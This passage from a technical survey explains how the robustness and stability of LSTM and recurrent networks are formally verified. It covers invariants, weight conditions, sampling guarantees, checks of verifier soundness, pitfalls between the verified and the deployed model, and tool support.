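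Their tool, RnnVerify, cuts the loop. It turns the old value vₜ₋₁ into an ordinary input m and adds the step number t as another input. The result is a feedforward network with one more neuron than the original, however many steps the property covers. To make up for the missing history, the tool limits m by a bound that depends on time, here m ≤ 3(t − 1), and checks this bound by induction:

```
start:   at t = 1,  m = 0 = 3(1 − 1)
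step:    if m ≤ 3(t − 1),  then ReLU(m + x) ≤ 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t
```

The value 3t is the bound for the next step, so the induction succeeds. At t = 5 the unit's value is at most 15, which proves the property. Marabou, an existing verifier for feedforward networks, checks both the induction step and the property.

RnnVerify finds the slope of the bound by binary search. It raises the slope if the induction fails, which means the slope is too small, and lowers it if the induction succeeds but the property remains unproved. The search is harder when a layer has several units, because their bounds depend on each other. In one example, slopes of 8 and 0 satisfy the induction for one unit but not for its neighbour. Raising the neighbour's slope from 0 to 2 then makes the induction fail for the first unit. The tool therefore uses a mixed-integer program to choose all the slopes in a layer together.

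Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six speaker-recognition networks, using 25 inputs at every length from 2 to 20 steps, for a total of 2,850 queries. It reported a proof for 1,919 queries (67%) and left the rest undecided. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes. On a smaller network, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds for a query over 180 steps, while RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, had not finished after 24 hours.

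These proofs don't establish full robustness, because each query tested only whether the speaker with the second-highest score could overtake the correct one and left the other 18 speakers unchecked. The exact star-set method also contradicted some of the tool's results on another network, as described earlier. The induction argument is sound, so the fault is probably in the implementation.

RnnVerify proved fewer cases at greater lengths because its bounds keep rising while the values in the network usually do not. An example is the unit hₜ = ReLU(0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) with inputs up to 0.6. The tightest bound that rises in a straight line from zero has a slope of 0.6, so it reaches 12 after 20 steps. But the unit never exceeds 1.2, because 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.2. This constant bound is ten times tighter at step 20 and holds for sequences of any length.

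### Polytopes that contain their own image

An invariant can also express relations between units. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020), Zhang, Shinn and colleagues looked for invariant polytopes in a network with seven ReLU state units. The network classifies a cloud of moving dots as drifting left or right, a task that neuroscientists give to people and animals. A run has 110 steps: 10 before the dots appear, 50 while they move and 50 for the answer.

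The method computes the reachable polytopes exactly at each step. For each polytope, it tries to build an invariant by computing the polytope's image after one more step. If the image lies inside the polytope, the polytope is an invariant, and if it is also safe, the analysis can stop following it. If the image extends outside the polytope, the method pushes the polytope's faces outward until they enclose the image, then checks again. It stops enlarging the polytope once the enlarged version includes unsafe states, and continues with the exact image.

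One test checked whether the network always gives the right answer when the evidence stays within a given range on one side. With a limit of 100 minutes per range, exact propagation with interval bounds settled 23 of 30 ranges, and adding invariants raised this to 27. The method failed on the other three because the polytopes had about 100,000 faces within 15 steps. The star-set tool NNV settled those three in about half a second each, since it does not list the faces. In a harder test, the evidence included one strong pulse in the opposite direction. The invariant method settled 23 of 48 ranges, and NNV's exact method settled 29.

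### From ReLU units to LSTM cells

Jacoby and colleagues think their technique could extend to LSTMs and GRUs but leave this to future work. The main difficulty is the induction step. It starts from a set of states, so the forget gate and the old cell state both vary, and the verifier has to enclose their product. The resulting enclosure must then fit inside the original set. A small enclosure error that a ten-step proof could tolerate may make this impossible, especially when the forget gate is close to 1 and the state shrinks very little at each step. In the earlier width model with its squared term, when the growth factor is 0.98, the next width is always larger than the current one.

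Zhang and colleagues' method also relies on a ReLU layer turning a polytope into a finite number of polytopes. An LSTM cell turns a polytope into a curved set, which the verifier would have to enclose before comparing it with the candidate invariant.

An invariant needs the same input limits at every step, so inputs that change over time cause a further problem, which also affects ReLU networks. Jacoby and colleagues repeated one input vector throughout each sequence, and Zhang and colleagues built separate invariants for the period with moving dots and the period for the answer. The frames of a spoken word differ, so limits wide enough to include all of them would also admit many other words.

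A solver that accepts the LSTM equations directly could avoid some of these difficulties. *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions* (Moradkhani, Fibich and Fränzle, 2023) uses the solver iSAT to verify safety properties of LSTMs. iSAT handles logical combinations of linear and nonlinear constraints, including exponential functions, so the analyst does not need to construct bounding planes.

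iSAT keeps an interval for every quantity and uses the constraints to narrow it. Suppose y = σ(x), x lies in [−1, 3], and a violation would require y ≥ 0.9. Then x must be at least 2.2, and the solver can discard the rest of its range. If an interval becomes empty, the case contains no violation. When narrowing stops making progress, the solver splits an interval and examines both parts.

Grundt et al. (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, added a narrowing rule specific to the sigmoid. They compared it with building the sigmoid from iSAT's basic arithmetic and with replacing the sigmoid with an approximation. Both versions that kept the true function clearly outperformed the approximation, and the special rule did at least as well as the basic arithmetic on every benchmark. The tests did not involve LSTMs. Moradkhani (2024), in *Verification of Neural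 Networks Containing Non-Linear Activation Functions*, still describes the size and nonlinearity of neural networks as a particular challenge for existing solvers.

In principle, such a solver could also perform the induction step for an LSTM by checking whether any permitted input can take a state in the candidate set outside that set. For 32 units, this check involves 160 sigmoids and tanhs and 96 products. The solver would only have to handle them for one time step, but splitting their intervals could still produce far too many cases.

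### Conditions on the weights

Control engineers often start from the weights instead of a set of states. They look for conditions that guarantee input-to-state stability (ISS), which limits the size of the state at step k as follows:

```
size of state  ≤  β(size of initial state, k) + γ(largest input) + γ_b(size of bias)
```

The term β falls to zero as k increases, so the bound eventually depends only on the inputs and the candidate's bias. The functions γ and γ_b equal zero at zero and increase from there.

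Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, proved that an LSTM with inputs between −1 and 1 has this property if

```
(1 + O)·F < 1
(1 + O)·I·‖U‖ < 1
```

F, I and O are again upper limits on the gates. Each limit is the sigmoid of the largest row sum, where a row sum adds the absolute values of the weights and bias in one row of the gate's matrices. ‖U‖ is the largest column sum of absolute values in the candidate's recurrent weights.

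The proof bounds the sum of the absolute values of all entries of c and h. In one step, the old cell state contributes at most F times its size to the new cell state, and the old hidden state contributes at most I·‖U‖ times its size. The new hidden state is at most O times as large as the new cell state, so the new total is at most 1 + O times the size of the new cell state. If (1 + O)·F and (1 + O)·I·‖U‖ are both below 1, the total shrinks at every step, apart from what the input and the bias add.

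The condition rules out the long memory for which designers usually choose an LSTM. The sigmoid of a non-negative sum is at least 0.5, so O is at least 0.5 and F has to be below 2/3. Each entry of the cell state then loses more than a third of its old content at every step, and less than 2% remains after ten steps. A forget-gate bias of 1, a common starting value in training, already makes F at least 0.73, which is above the limit.

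More recent conditions allow a longer memory. De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks*, require only

```
F + I·‖U‖ < 1
```

where ‖U‖ is now the largest row sum. F can be 0.9 if I·‖U‖ is below 0.1, so the network can keep old content for a long time as long as its hidden state has little influence on the candidate. A 2021 condition by Enrico Terzi and colleagues has a similar form but also includes the output gate.

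Ordinary training is unlikely to satisfy such conditions, so the designer has to enforce them. Bonassi and colleagues included their conditions as constraints when they trained a five-unit LSTM to model a tank in which acid and alkaline streams neutralise each other. After an initial transient, the network's fit to the validation data was 98%.

De Carli and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss whenever F + I·‖U‖ exceeded 0.95. Because a penalty doesn't guarantee that the stability condition holds, they saved only weights that met it. They modelled an industrial oven with three LSTM layers of 88, 33 and 68 units. The stable LSTM predicted temperatures better than the same network trained without the penalty, which did not meet the condition. The comparison used only one test experiment, but it suggests that stability need not reduce accuracy when the real system is stable.

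Enforcing stability on a network can produce a poor model if the system it models is not stable. The survey *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (Bonassi, Farina and colleagues, 2021) advises designers to check first that the system's behaviour looks stable. A pendulum that has to balance upright, for example, would fail this check.

Stability conditions also give an explicit bound on the state, but it can be very loose. With De Carli and colleagues' condition, the bound after the effect of the initial state has faded is

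```
I·(contribution of input and bias to the candidate's sum) / (1 − F − I·‖U‖)
```

With F = 0.75, I = 0.7, ‖U‖ = 0.3 and a contribution of 0.6, the formula gives 0.42/0.04 = 10.5, while the forget-gate invariant C gives 0.7 × tanh(0.9)/0.25, or about 2.0. The formula gives a larger value because the stability proof replaces tanh(z) with z, which is accurate for small values but ignores that tanh never exceeds 1. Bonassi and colleagues warned in 2019 that their bound might be too conservative, and they did not compute it for their network. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) likewise describes earlier LSTM stability checks as constraining the weights and biases conservatively.

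### How far two runs can drift apart

Robustness concerns the difference between two runs, one with the original inputs and one with disturbed inputs. Input-to-state stability (ISS) bounds the size of each state but does not require the two states to approach each other. Incremental input-to-state stability is a stronger property that bounds the difference between the states in terms of the difference between the inputs.

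In the 2021 survey, Bonassi and colleagues point out that this property directly gives a robustness guarantee. Suppose each step multiplies the distance between two states by at most 0.96, and the disturbance adds at most 0.005. The distance can then never exceed 0.005/0.04 = 0.125. If the difference between two class scores gives each of 32 hidden entries a weight of 0.2 or −0.2, the disturbance can change that difference by at most 0.2 × √32 × 0.125, or about 0.14. The analyst only has to run the network once on the original sequence and find the steps where the correct class leads by more than this bound. At those steps, the disturbance cannot reverse the order of the two classes. The guarantee holds even when the inputs change from step to step, which removes one of the obstacles to using an invariant.

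Yoshihara and colleagues derive a condition for this property from their tighter invariant. If Δc and Δh are the distances between the cell states and hidden states of two runs with the same inputs, one step gives

```
new Δc ≤ F·Δc + a·Δh
new Δh ≤ O·(new Δc) + ¼·tanh(C)·‖U_o‖·Δh

a = ¼·‖U_f‖·C + I·‖U_g‖ + ¼·‖U_i‖·G
```

The matrices U_f, U_i, U_o and U_g hold the recurrent weights of the three gates and the candidate, and ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. C appears in the expression for a because a large cell state magnifies any difference in the forget gate. The two inequalities define a 2 × 2 matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is the long-run factor by which the distances change per step. The property holds if this factor is below 1.

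For the one-unit LSTM in the table above, the factor is 1.02 with the bound C = 1.40, so the check fails. Recomputing the invariant once lowers C to 0.77 and the factor to 0.96, so the check succeeds. Further rounds of recomputation lower the factor to 0.94, which halves the distance about every 11 steps.

Yoshihara and colleagues use the factor to bound the recovery time, the number of steps the output takes to return to normal after a burst of faulty input ends. The bound depends only on the weights, so it holds for every burst within the permitted input range. In tests on 20 LSTMs with random weights, recomputing the invariant 20 times reduced the factor by 32% on average, and all 20 networks then met the condition. On a model of two connected water tanks, recomputing helped much less.

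They also trained the tank model with a penalty that pushes the factor below a chosen target. Lower targets shortened the recovery time but increased the prediction error. They expect this conflict to be worse in tasks that need long memory, because a network that quickly forgets a fault also forgets useful information.

### Sampling instead of a proof

Since their analytic bound was likely to be loose, Bonassi and colleagues estimated the range of the acid tank model's output by sampling. They used the scenario approach, a method that turns a number of random simulations into a statistical guarantee. The analyst draws N initial states and input sequences at random, runs the network on each and records the largest output magnitude. The number of runs has to satisfy

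```
N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1)
```

In this formula, ε is an upper bound on the violation probability, which is the chance that a new random run exceeds the recorded maximum. This ε is unrelated to the perturbation radius. The bound holds with confidence 1 − β. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.000001, the formula requires 2,964 runs.

This works because the recorded maximum is almost certain to exceed any level that 1% of all runs exceed. If L is such a level, the chance that none of 2,964 independent runs exceeds it is 0.99²⁹⁶⁴, or about 10⁻¹³. The formula gives more runs than necessary here because it also covers problems with more than one unknown. For a single maximum, 1,375 runs would give the same confidence of 1 − 0.000001.

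The number of runs does not depend on the size of the network or the length of the sequence. Each run in the test had 2,000 steps of ten seconds, far more steps than in the gate-product proofs described earlier. The resulting range was almost the same as that of the simulated plant.

The guarantee is much weaker than a proof. It allows up to 1% of runs to exceed the bound by any amount. A run of 2,000 steps lasts about five and a half hours, so a plant that operates all year completes about 1,577 runs, and 16 of them could exceed the bound without contradicting the guarantee. Reducing ε to one in a million would take about 30 million simulations. Increasing the confidence by lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² takes far fewer, raising the number of simulations only from 2,964 to 5,727.

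The result also depends on how the analyst draws the inputs. Bonassi and colleagues used signals that stay constant for 300 to 2,000 seconds before jumping to a new random level. The guarantee doesn't apply to a signal that changes every ten seconds, or to a worst-case sequence that an attacker searches for. Such a sequence may be so rare among random signals that no practical number of samples would include it. The method is unsound by verification standards, as is the competition tool SobolBox, which also relies on samples.

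## Checking and comparing verification results

Running an LSTM on sample inputs cannot prove that it is safe, but a single run with a value outside a computed set shows that the set is wrong. Anyone with the network and the verifier's intermediate results can therefore test a claimed proof without repeating it. It makes sense to look first for sets that are too small, because they invalidate a proof, and then for sets that are too large, which only weaken it.

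### Testing the sets and the planes

The analyst starts by drawing random input sequences from the permitted boxes and running the network on them. At every step, both h and c must lie inside the computed sets. A single value outside them shows that the method or its code is unsound. Checking only the output isn't enough, because a later tanh can hide the fault. If c reaches 6 but the verifier's upper limit is 4, tanh(6) and tanh(4) differ by less than 0.001.

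This check would have caught the wrong range for c2 in the two-unit example by Ryou and colleagues, because running the cell at x = 1.2 gives a value outside that range. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, a tool in the 2026 competition, makes such comparisons automatically to find faults in verifiers.

Random input sequences seldom produce outputs near the edge of the reachable set. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 inputs, each between −ε and ε. Its largest possible value is 100ε, but the highest of a million random sums would typically be only about 28ε. The sample should therefore also include sequences in which every input is at one end of its range, with the ends chosen to push an output up or down as far as possible.

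The next check compares each bounding plane with the surface σ(x)·tanh(y) on a fine grid. It finds planes that cut through the surface in places that the sampled runs never visit. A plane could still cross the surface between grid points, but the slopes limit by how much. The surface changes by at most 1/4 per unit of x and 1 per unit of y. If the grid spacing is s and the plane is Ax + By + C, the distance between plane and surface can be smaller than at the nearest grid point by at most

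```
(s/2)·(1/4 + |A| + 1 + |B|)
```

For the plane 0.04u + 0.46c2 + 0.01 from the two-unit example and s = 0.001, this is less than 0.0009. If the plane passes the check at every grid point, lowering it by 0.0009 guarantees it is sound. The grid has about 650,000 points, few enough for an ordinary computer to check. PROVER's exact correction makes this lowering unnecessary, but checking the grid still tests whether the code applies the correction properly.

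The tests should include every kind of rectangle that the code treats separately. Cert-RNN uses different formulas for different combinations of signs, so a mistake in one formula may not show up when testing the others. Very narrow rectangles also need testing, because the formulas divide by the width of each range. When an attacker can change only the last frame, all the ranges at earlier steps have zero width.

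Plotting the computed width of each state entry over time, together with the spread of the sampled runs, shows where the analysis loses precision. If both grow at the same rate, the network is probably amplifying the disturbance. If only the computed width grows, most of the growth probably comes from the enclosures. Widths close to 2 for most entries of h mean that the analysis has lost nearly all information about the input. If the width shrinks after the first few steps, the analyst should check whether the tool disturbed the later frames at all.

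### The gap between attack and certificate

An attack searches for the smallest ε at which some permitted sequence changes the network's answer. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the inputs in small steps that raise the score of a wrong class and returns them to the box whenever they leave it. If an attack succeeds at an ε that the verifier has certified for the same input, the certificate is false.

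If the certificate is sound, the true threshold lies between the certified radius and the attack's radius. In Ko and colleagues' tests of POPQORN on LSTMs that read a digit in seven frames, the certified radius averaged 0.0165 and the attack's radius averaged 0.2635, 16 times as much. A typical image in that test is therefore safe at ε = 0.01 and vulnerable at 0.3, but its status at 0.1 is unknown. With four frames the ratio was about 13, and with fourteen it was 32. These are averages, so a particular image may have a much smaller certified radius, and a claim about that image should use the radius certified for it.

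Certified shares can be compared with attack results in the same way. In Shi and colleagues' test on 100 digits, GenBaB proved 84 robust and an attack succeeded on 2. The other 14 were undecided, so the true robust share is between 84% and 98%. On the photographs with a 64-unit LSTM, GenBaB proved 14 of 100 robust and the attack succeeded on none, which left 86 undecided.

The width of the gap alone does not show whether stronger attacks would lower the upper end, tighter bounds would raise the lower end, or both. Attacks on LSTMs can fail because they follow gradients, which become very small when gates saturate. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 at zero but 0.0025 at 6, so an attack may miss a harmful disturbance that has to pass through a gate that is almost fully open or closed.

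Because attacks can miss counterexamples, a wrong proof may go unnoticed. When two tools' results conflict in the competition, the tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a wrong proof counts as correct. Two of the competition's benchmarks address this by using problems with known answers. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. SAT ReLU translates 100 logical formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, into small networks.

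Neither benchmark contains an LSTM, but an analyst can test an LSTM verifier in a similar way. If a long search finds an input sequence within the box for which an output reaches 0.83, the analyst can ask the verifier to prove that this output never exceeds 0.82. If the verifier reports a proof, the verifier is unsound.

### Differences between the verified and the deployed model

A correct proof is useless if the verified network differs from the deployed one. Setting ε = 0 is a quick way to check for this, because each input set is then a single point and the computed output should match the deployed system's output almost exactly. If it doesn't, one of the following differences is a likely cause.

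Some LSTMs, including Glunt and colleagues', use the three-segment hard sigmoid in their gates. It was also the default for LSTM layers in early versions of the Keras library. Some libraries give the middle segment a slope of 0.2 and others 1/6. With a slope of 0.2, the hard sigmoid gives 1 for an input of 2.5, while the true sigmoid gives 0.924. A forget gate held at this input for 20 steps keeps all of the old cell state with the hard sigmoid, but only 21% with the true sigmoid.

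The order of the gates also differs between tools and formats. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, stacks the weights in the order input gate, forget gate, candidate, output gate. ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, uses the order input, output, forget, candidate. All four blocks have the same shape, so a program that reads the weights in the wrong order will run without an error but analyse the wrong network.

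PyTorch also stores two bias vectors for each gate and adds them. If a converter reads only one, the verified network's gates have the wrong bias. Suppose both vectors contribute 1 to a forget gate whose other inputs are zero. The deployed gate equals σ(2) = 0.881 and keeps 28% of the cell state after ten steps, while the verified gate equals σ(1) = 0.731 and keeps only 4%. Disturbances therefore decay much faster in the verified network than in the real one, so the verifier's bounds may be too tight.

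The deployed network also often starts from a different state than the proof assumes. A proof for ten steps from a zero state covers only the first ten steps after a reset. A controller that carries its state from one batch of measurements to the next starts the second batch from a state the proof does not cover. The analyst can either reset the deployed network as the proof assumes or start the analysis from a set that contains every state the network may start from.

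Preprocessing can change the meaning of ε. If a program divides pixel values by 0.31 before passing them to the network, a radius of 0.01 at the network's input corresponds to 0.0031 in the image. For speech, if a proof leaves out the processing steps, its ε applies to the frequency features and does not correspond to any particular loudness.

In a control system, the model of the machine can differ from the real machine. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested a feedforward network that controls a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, checking the five seconds after that vehicle brakes. They had trained the controller on a linear model of the cars, and with that model it was safe when the leading vehicle started at 29 to 30 metres per second. When they added a small friction term, the controller was unsafe in every case they tested, a result they call surprising. At 30 metres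 per second, the friction term is 0.09, compared with 10 for the braking command in the same equation.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but both the verifier and the deployed network round their results. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. In that format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the first addition rounds away the 1.

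Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can produce a false proof. They deliberately built networks that combine very large and very small numbers to deceive MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory, and it reported them robust although counterexamples existed. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but someone who supplies a network together with its proof could use the method to hide a fault.

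Rounding can also cause errors accidentally, as when Choi and colleagues' solver wrongly reported that star sets were empty. To detect this, one can check the values from the original, undisturbed run against the set's constraints. That run always belongs to the set, so its values must satisfy all the constraints. If they do and the solver still reports an empty set, the solver is wrong.

Tools handle rounding differently. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds remain sound under floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, but they don't claim this for GPUs. α,β-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. PROVER includes a margin of 0.00001 when it bounds the squares in speech preprocessing, which keeps the logarithm defined. If a tool doesn't control rounding, a lower bound of 0.05 on the margin between two classes is reasonably safe, but a bound of 0.000001 needs at least a second calculation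 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Counterexamples very close to the decision boundary raise the same issue. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions within a fixed tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, two contradictory answers could then both be correct, one for the original problem and one for the relaxed problem. In 2026 the judges allowed no tolerance on the input and ran each counterexample in a fixed version of the software. If the output met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the judges did not use the result against a tool that had reported a proof.

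Every counterexample is worth rerunning. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, returned invalid ones because of a late bug in the code that prepared them for output.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

In their own tests of POPQORN, Ko and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.0202 for four frames when the attacker could change all of them. Du and colleagues later measured 0.0093 for POPQORN with four frames when the attacker could change only one. That attacker has fewer options, so the second radius should have been larger. The two studies must have used different networks, images or settings, so combining their figures in one ranking would be a mistake.

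Testing a verifier on few inputs gives an imprecise estimate of how often it succeeds. Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER with POPQORN on ten images but used 100 for their other tests. If a verifier proves 9 of 10 images robust, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all images it would prove robust runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it proves 90 of 100, the interval runs from 82% to 95%.

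Ryou and colleagues calculate the certified share using only inputs that the network classifies correctly without a disturbance. This is reasonable, since proving that a wrong answer is stable is pointless, but it makes the share higher than it would be over all inputs. Their spoken-digit network was 83.6% accurate, and PROVER with single planes certified 86% of the correctly classified recordings at −90 dB. That suggests correct and certified answers for about 72% of all recordings. On Google Speech Commands, the accuracy was 80% and the best certified share at −100 dB was 46%, which gives about 37%.

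The inputs for some benchmarks are selected even more strictly. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark excludes images that an attack could break and images that a simple method could already verify. A low share of verified images among those that remain does not mean that the network is fragile.

Lin and colleagues count an image as a failure if its verification takes more than 120 seconds. A longer limit can only raise the certified share, but it may still leave some cases undecided. With 1,000 seconds per task, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks undecided on a set of image classifiers designed to be robust, including 14% of the tasks for one network.

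Researchers who propose a new method usually rerun the older ones, often with different settings. Lin and colleagues tested PROVER at ε = 0.012, while Ryou and colleagues had mainly used 0.01. The table shows the share of inputs that PROVER certified using single planes on networks with four input frames and 32-unit layers.

| Layers | ε = 0.010, original test | ε = 0.012, rerun | ε = 0.013, original test |
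|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 45% | not reported |
| 2 | 73% | 49% | 39% |

For two layers, the rerun's result lies between the original results. For one layer, the share drops by almost half when ε increases by a fifth, which suggests that the new network or PROVER's settings differed in some other way. One of DeepPrism's largest leads over PROVER, 83% to 45%, comes from this one-layer network, so that lead may overstate DeepPrism's advantage.

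Another reason to doubt the RNN-Guard results in the same study is that the certified shares on spoken digits at the five disturbance levels (51%, 39%, 27%, 11% and 0%) are identical to those on movie reviews at the first five levels. Two unrelated datasets are very unlikely to give identical results, so at least one column is probably a copying error.

Most of the digit tests cut an image of 784 pixels into four or seven frames, so the network reads 196 or 112 numbers at each step. A network that processes sensor data typically reads a few numbers at each of many steps. The share of images that PROVER verified already fell sharply between four frames and seven, so a result for four steps is weak evidence of how a method will perform on a sequence of 100. The spoken-digit recordings, with about 15 frames each, are closer to practical use.

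### Tools that accept LSTM layers

Documentation often mentions "recurrent" networks without naming the LSTM, which may mean only plain recurrent networks without gates. The table is based on the developers' descriptions and published tests.

| Tool | Support for LSTMs | Meaning of a reported proof |
|---|---|---|
| StarV | Names LSTM and GRU layers; imports PyTorch and ONNX models | The computed set contains every output |
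| auto_LiRPA with α,β-CROWN | Names recurrent networks; two groups have run it on LSTMs | The bounds contain every output, apart from rounding |
| PyRAT | Names recurrent networks | The bounds contain every output, including rounding on an ordinary processor |
| NNV | Names recurrent networks | With star sets, the set contains every output; with its statistical method, the guarantee is only probabilistic |
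| SobolBox | Treats an ONNX model as a black box | No sampled run violated the property |

None of these tools is complete for an LSTM with true sigmoid and tanh functions, so any of them may return "unknown" however long it runs.

StarV has the clearest documented support for LSTMs. Tran and colleagues list the LSTM by name and tested it, but they disturbed only the first two time steps. For disturbances at every step, α,β-CROWN has more evidence, because Shi and colleagues tested it that way.

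NNV handled only feedforward and convolutional networks in 2020 and has since added recurrent ones. Pal and Johnson, whose group develops NNV, have verified LSTM audio classifiers with star sets, but a user should still test the tool on a small LSTM before relying on it. NNV's Python successor, n2v, first entered the competition in 2026, and its developers do not mention recurrent networks when describing it. The code for PROVER and DeepPrism is public, but both are research prototypes. PROVER was written for software versions from 2020, so it may need repairs to run on a current system.

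If a tool rejects the LSTM layer, an engineer can often unroll the network and write each step as matrix multiplications, sigmoids, tanhs and entry-by-entry products. The tool then needs to support only these operations, including products of two varying quantities. The check at ε = 0 shows whether the rewritten network matches the original.

The annual competition is little help in choosing a tool for LSTMs. Kaulen and colleagues list the network types of all 25 scored benchmarks from 2025, and none is recurrent. The benchmark closest to a typical LSTM task uses convolutional networks to estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings.

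The organisers' overview lists the network types for 25 of the 30 benchmarks in 2026, and again none of these is recurrent. Of the five new benchmarks, one uses convolutional image classifiers and two are variants of the feedforward ACAS Xu benchmark. The overview does not list the network types for the other two, which concern adaptive cruise control and a task called "smart turn".

The competition rankings therefore mainly measure performance on other architectures. A tool can rank highly using methods for ReLU networks that don't help with gate products. The penalty for wrong answers gives developers less reason to find errors in LSTM code that no benchmark runs, so users have to test a tool more themselves for an LSTM than for a ReLU network.
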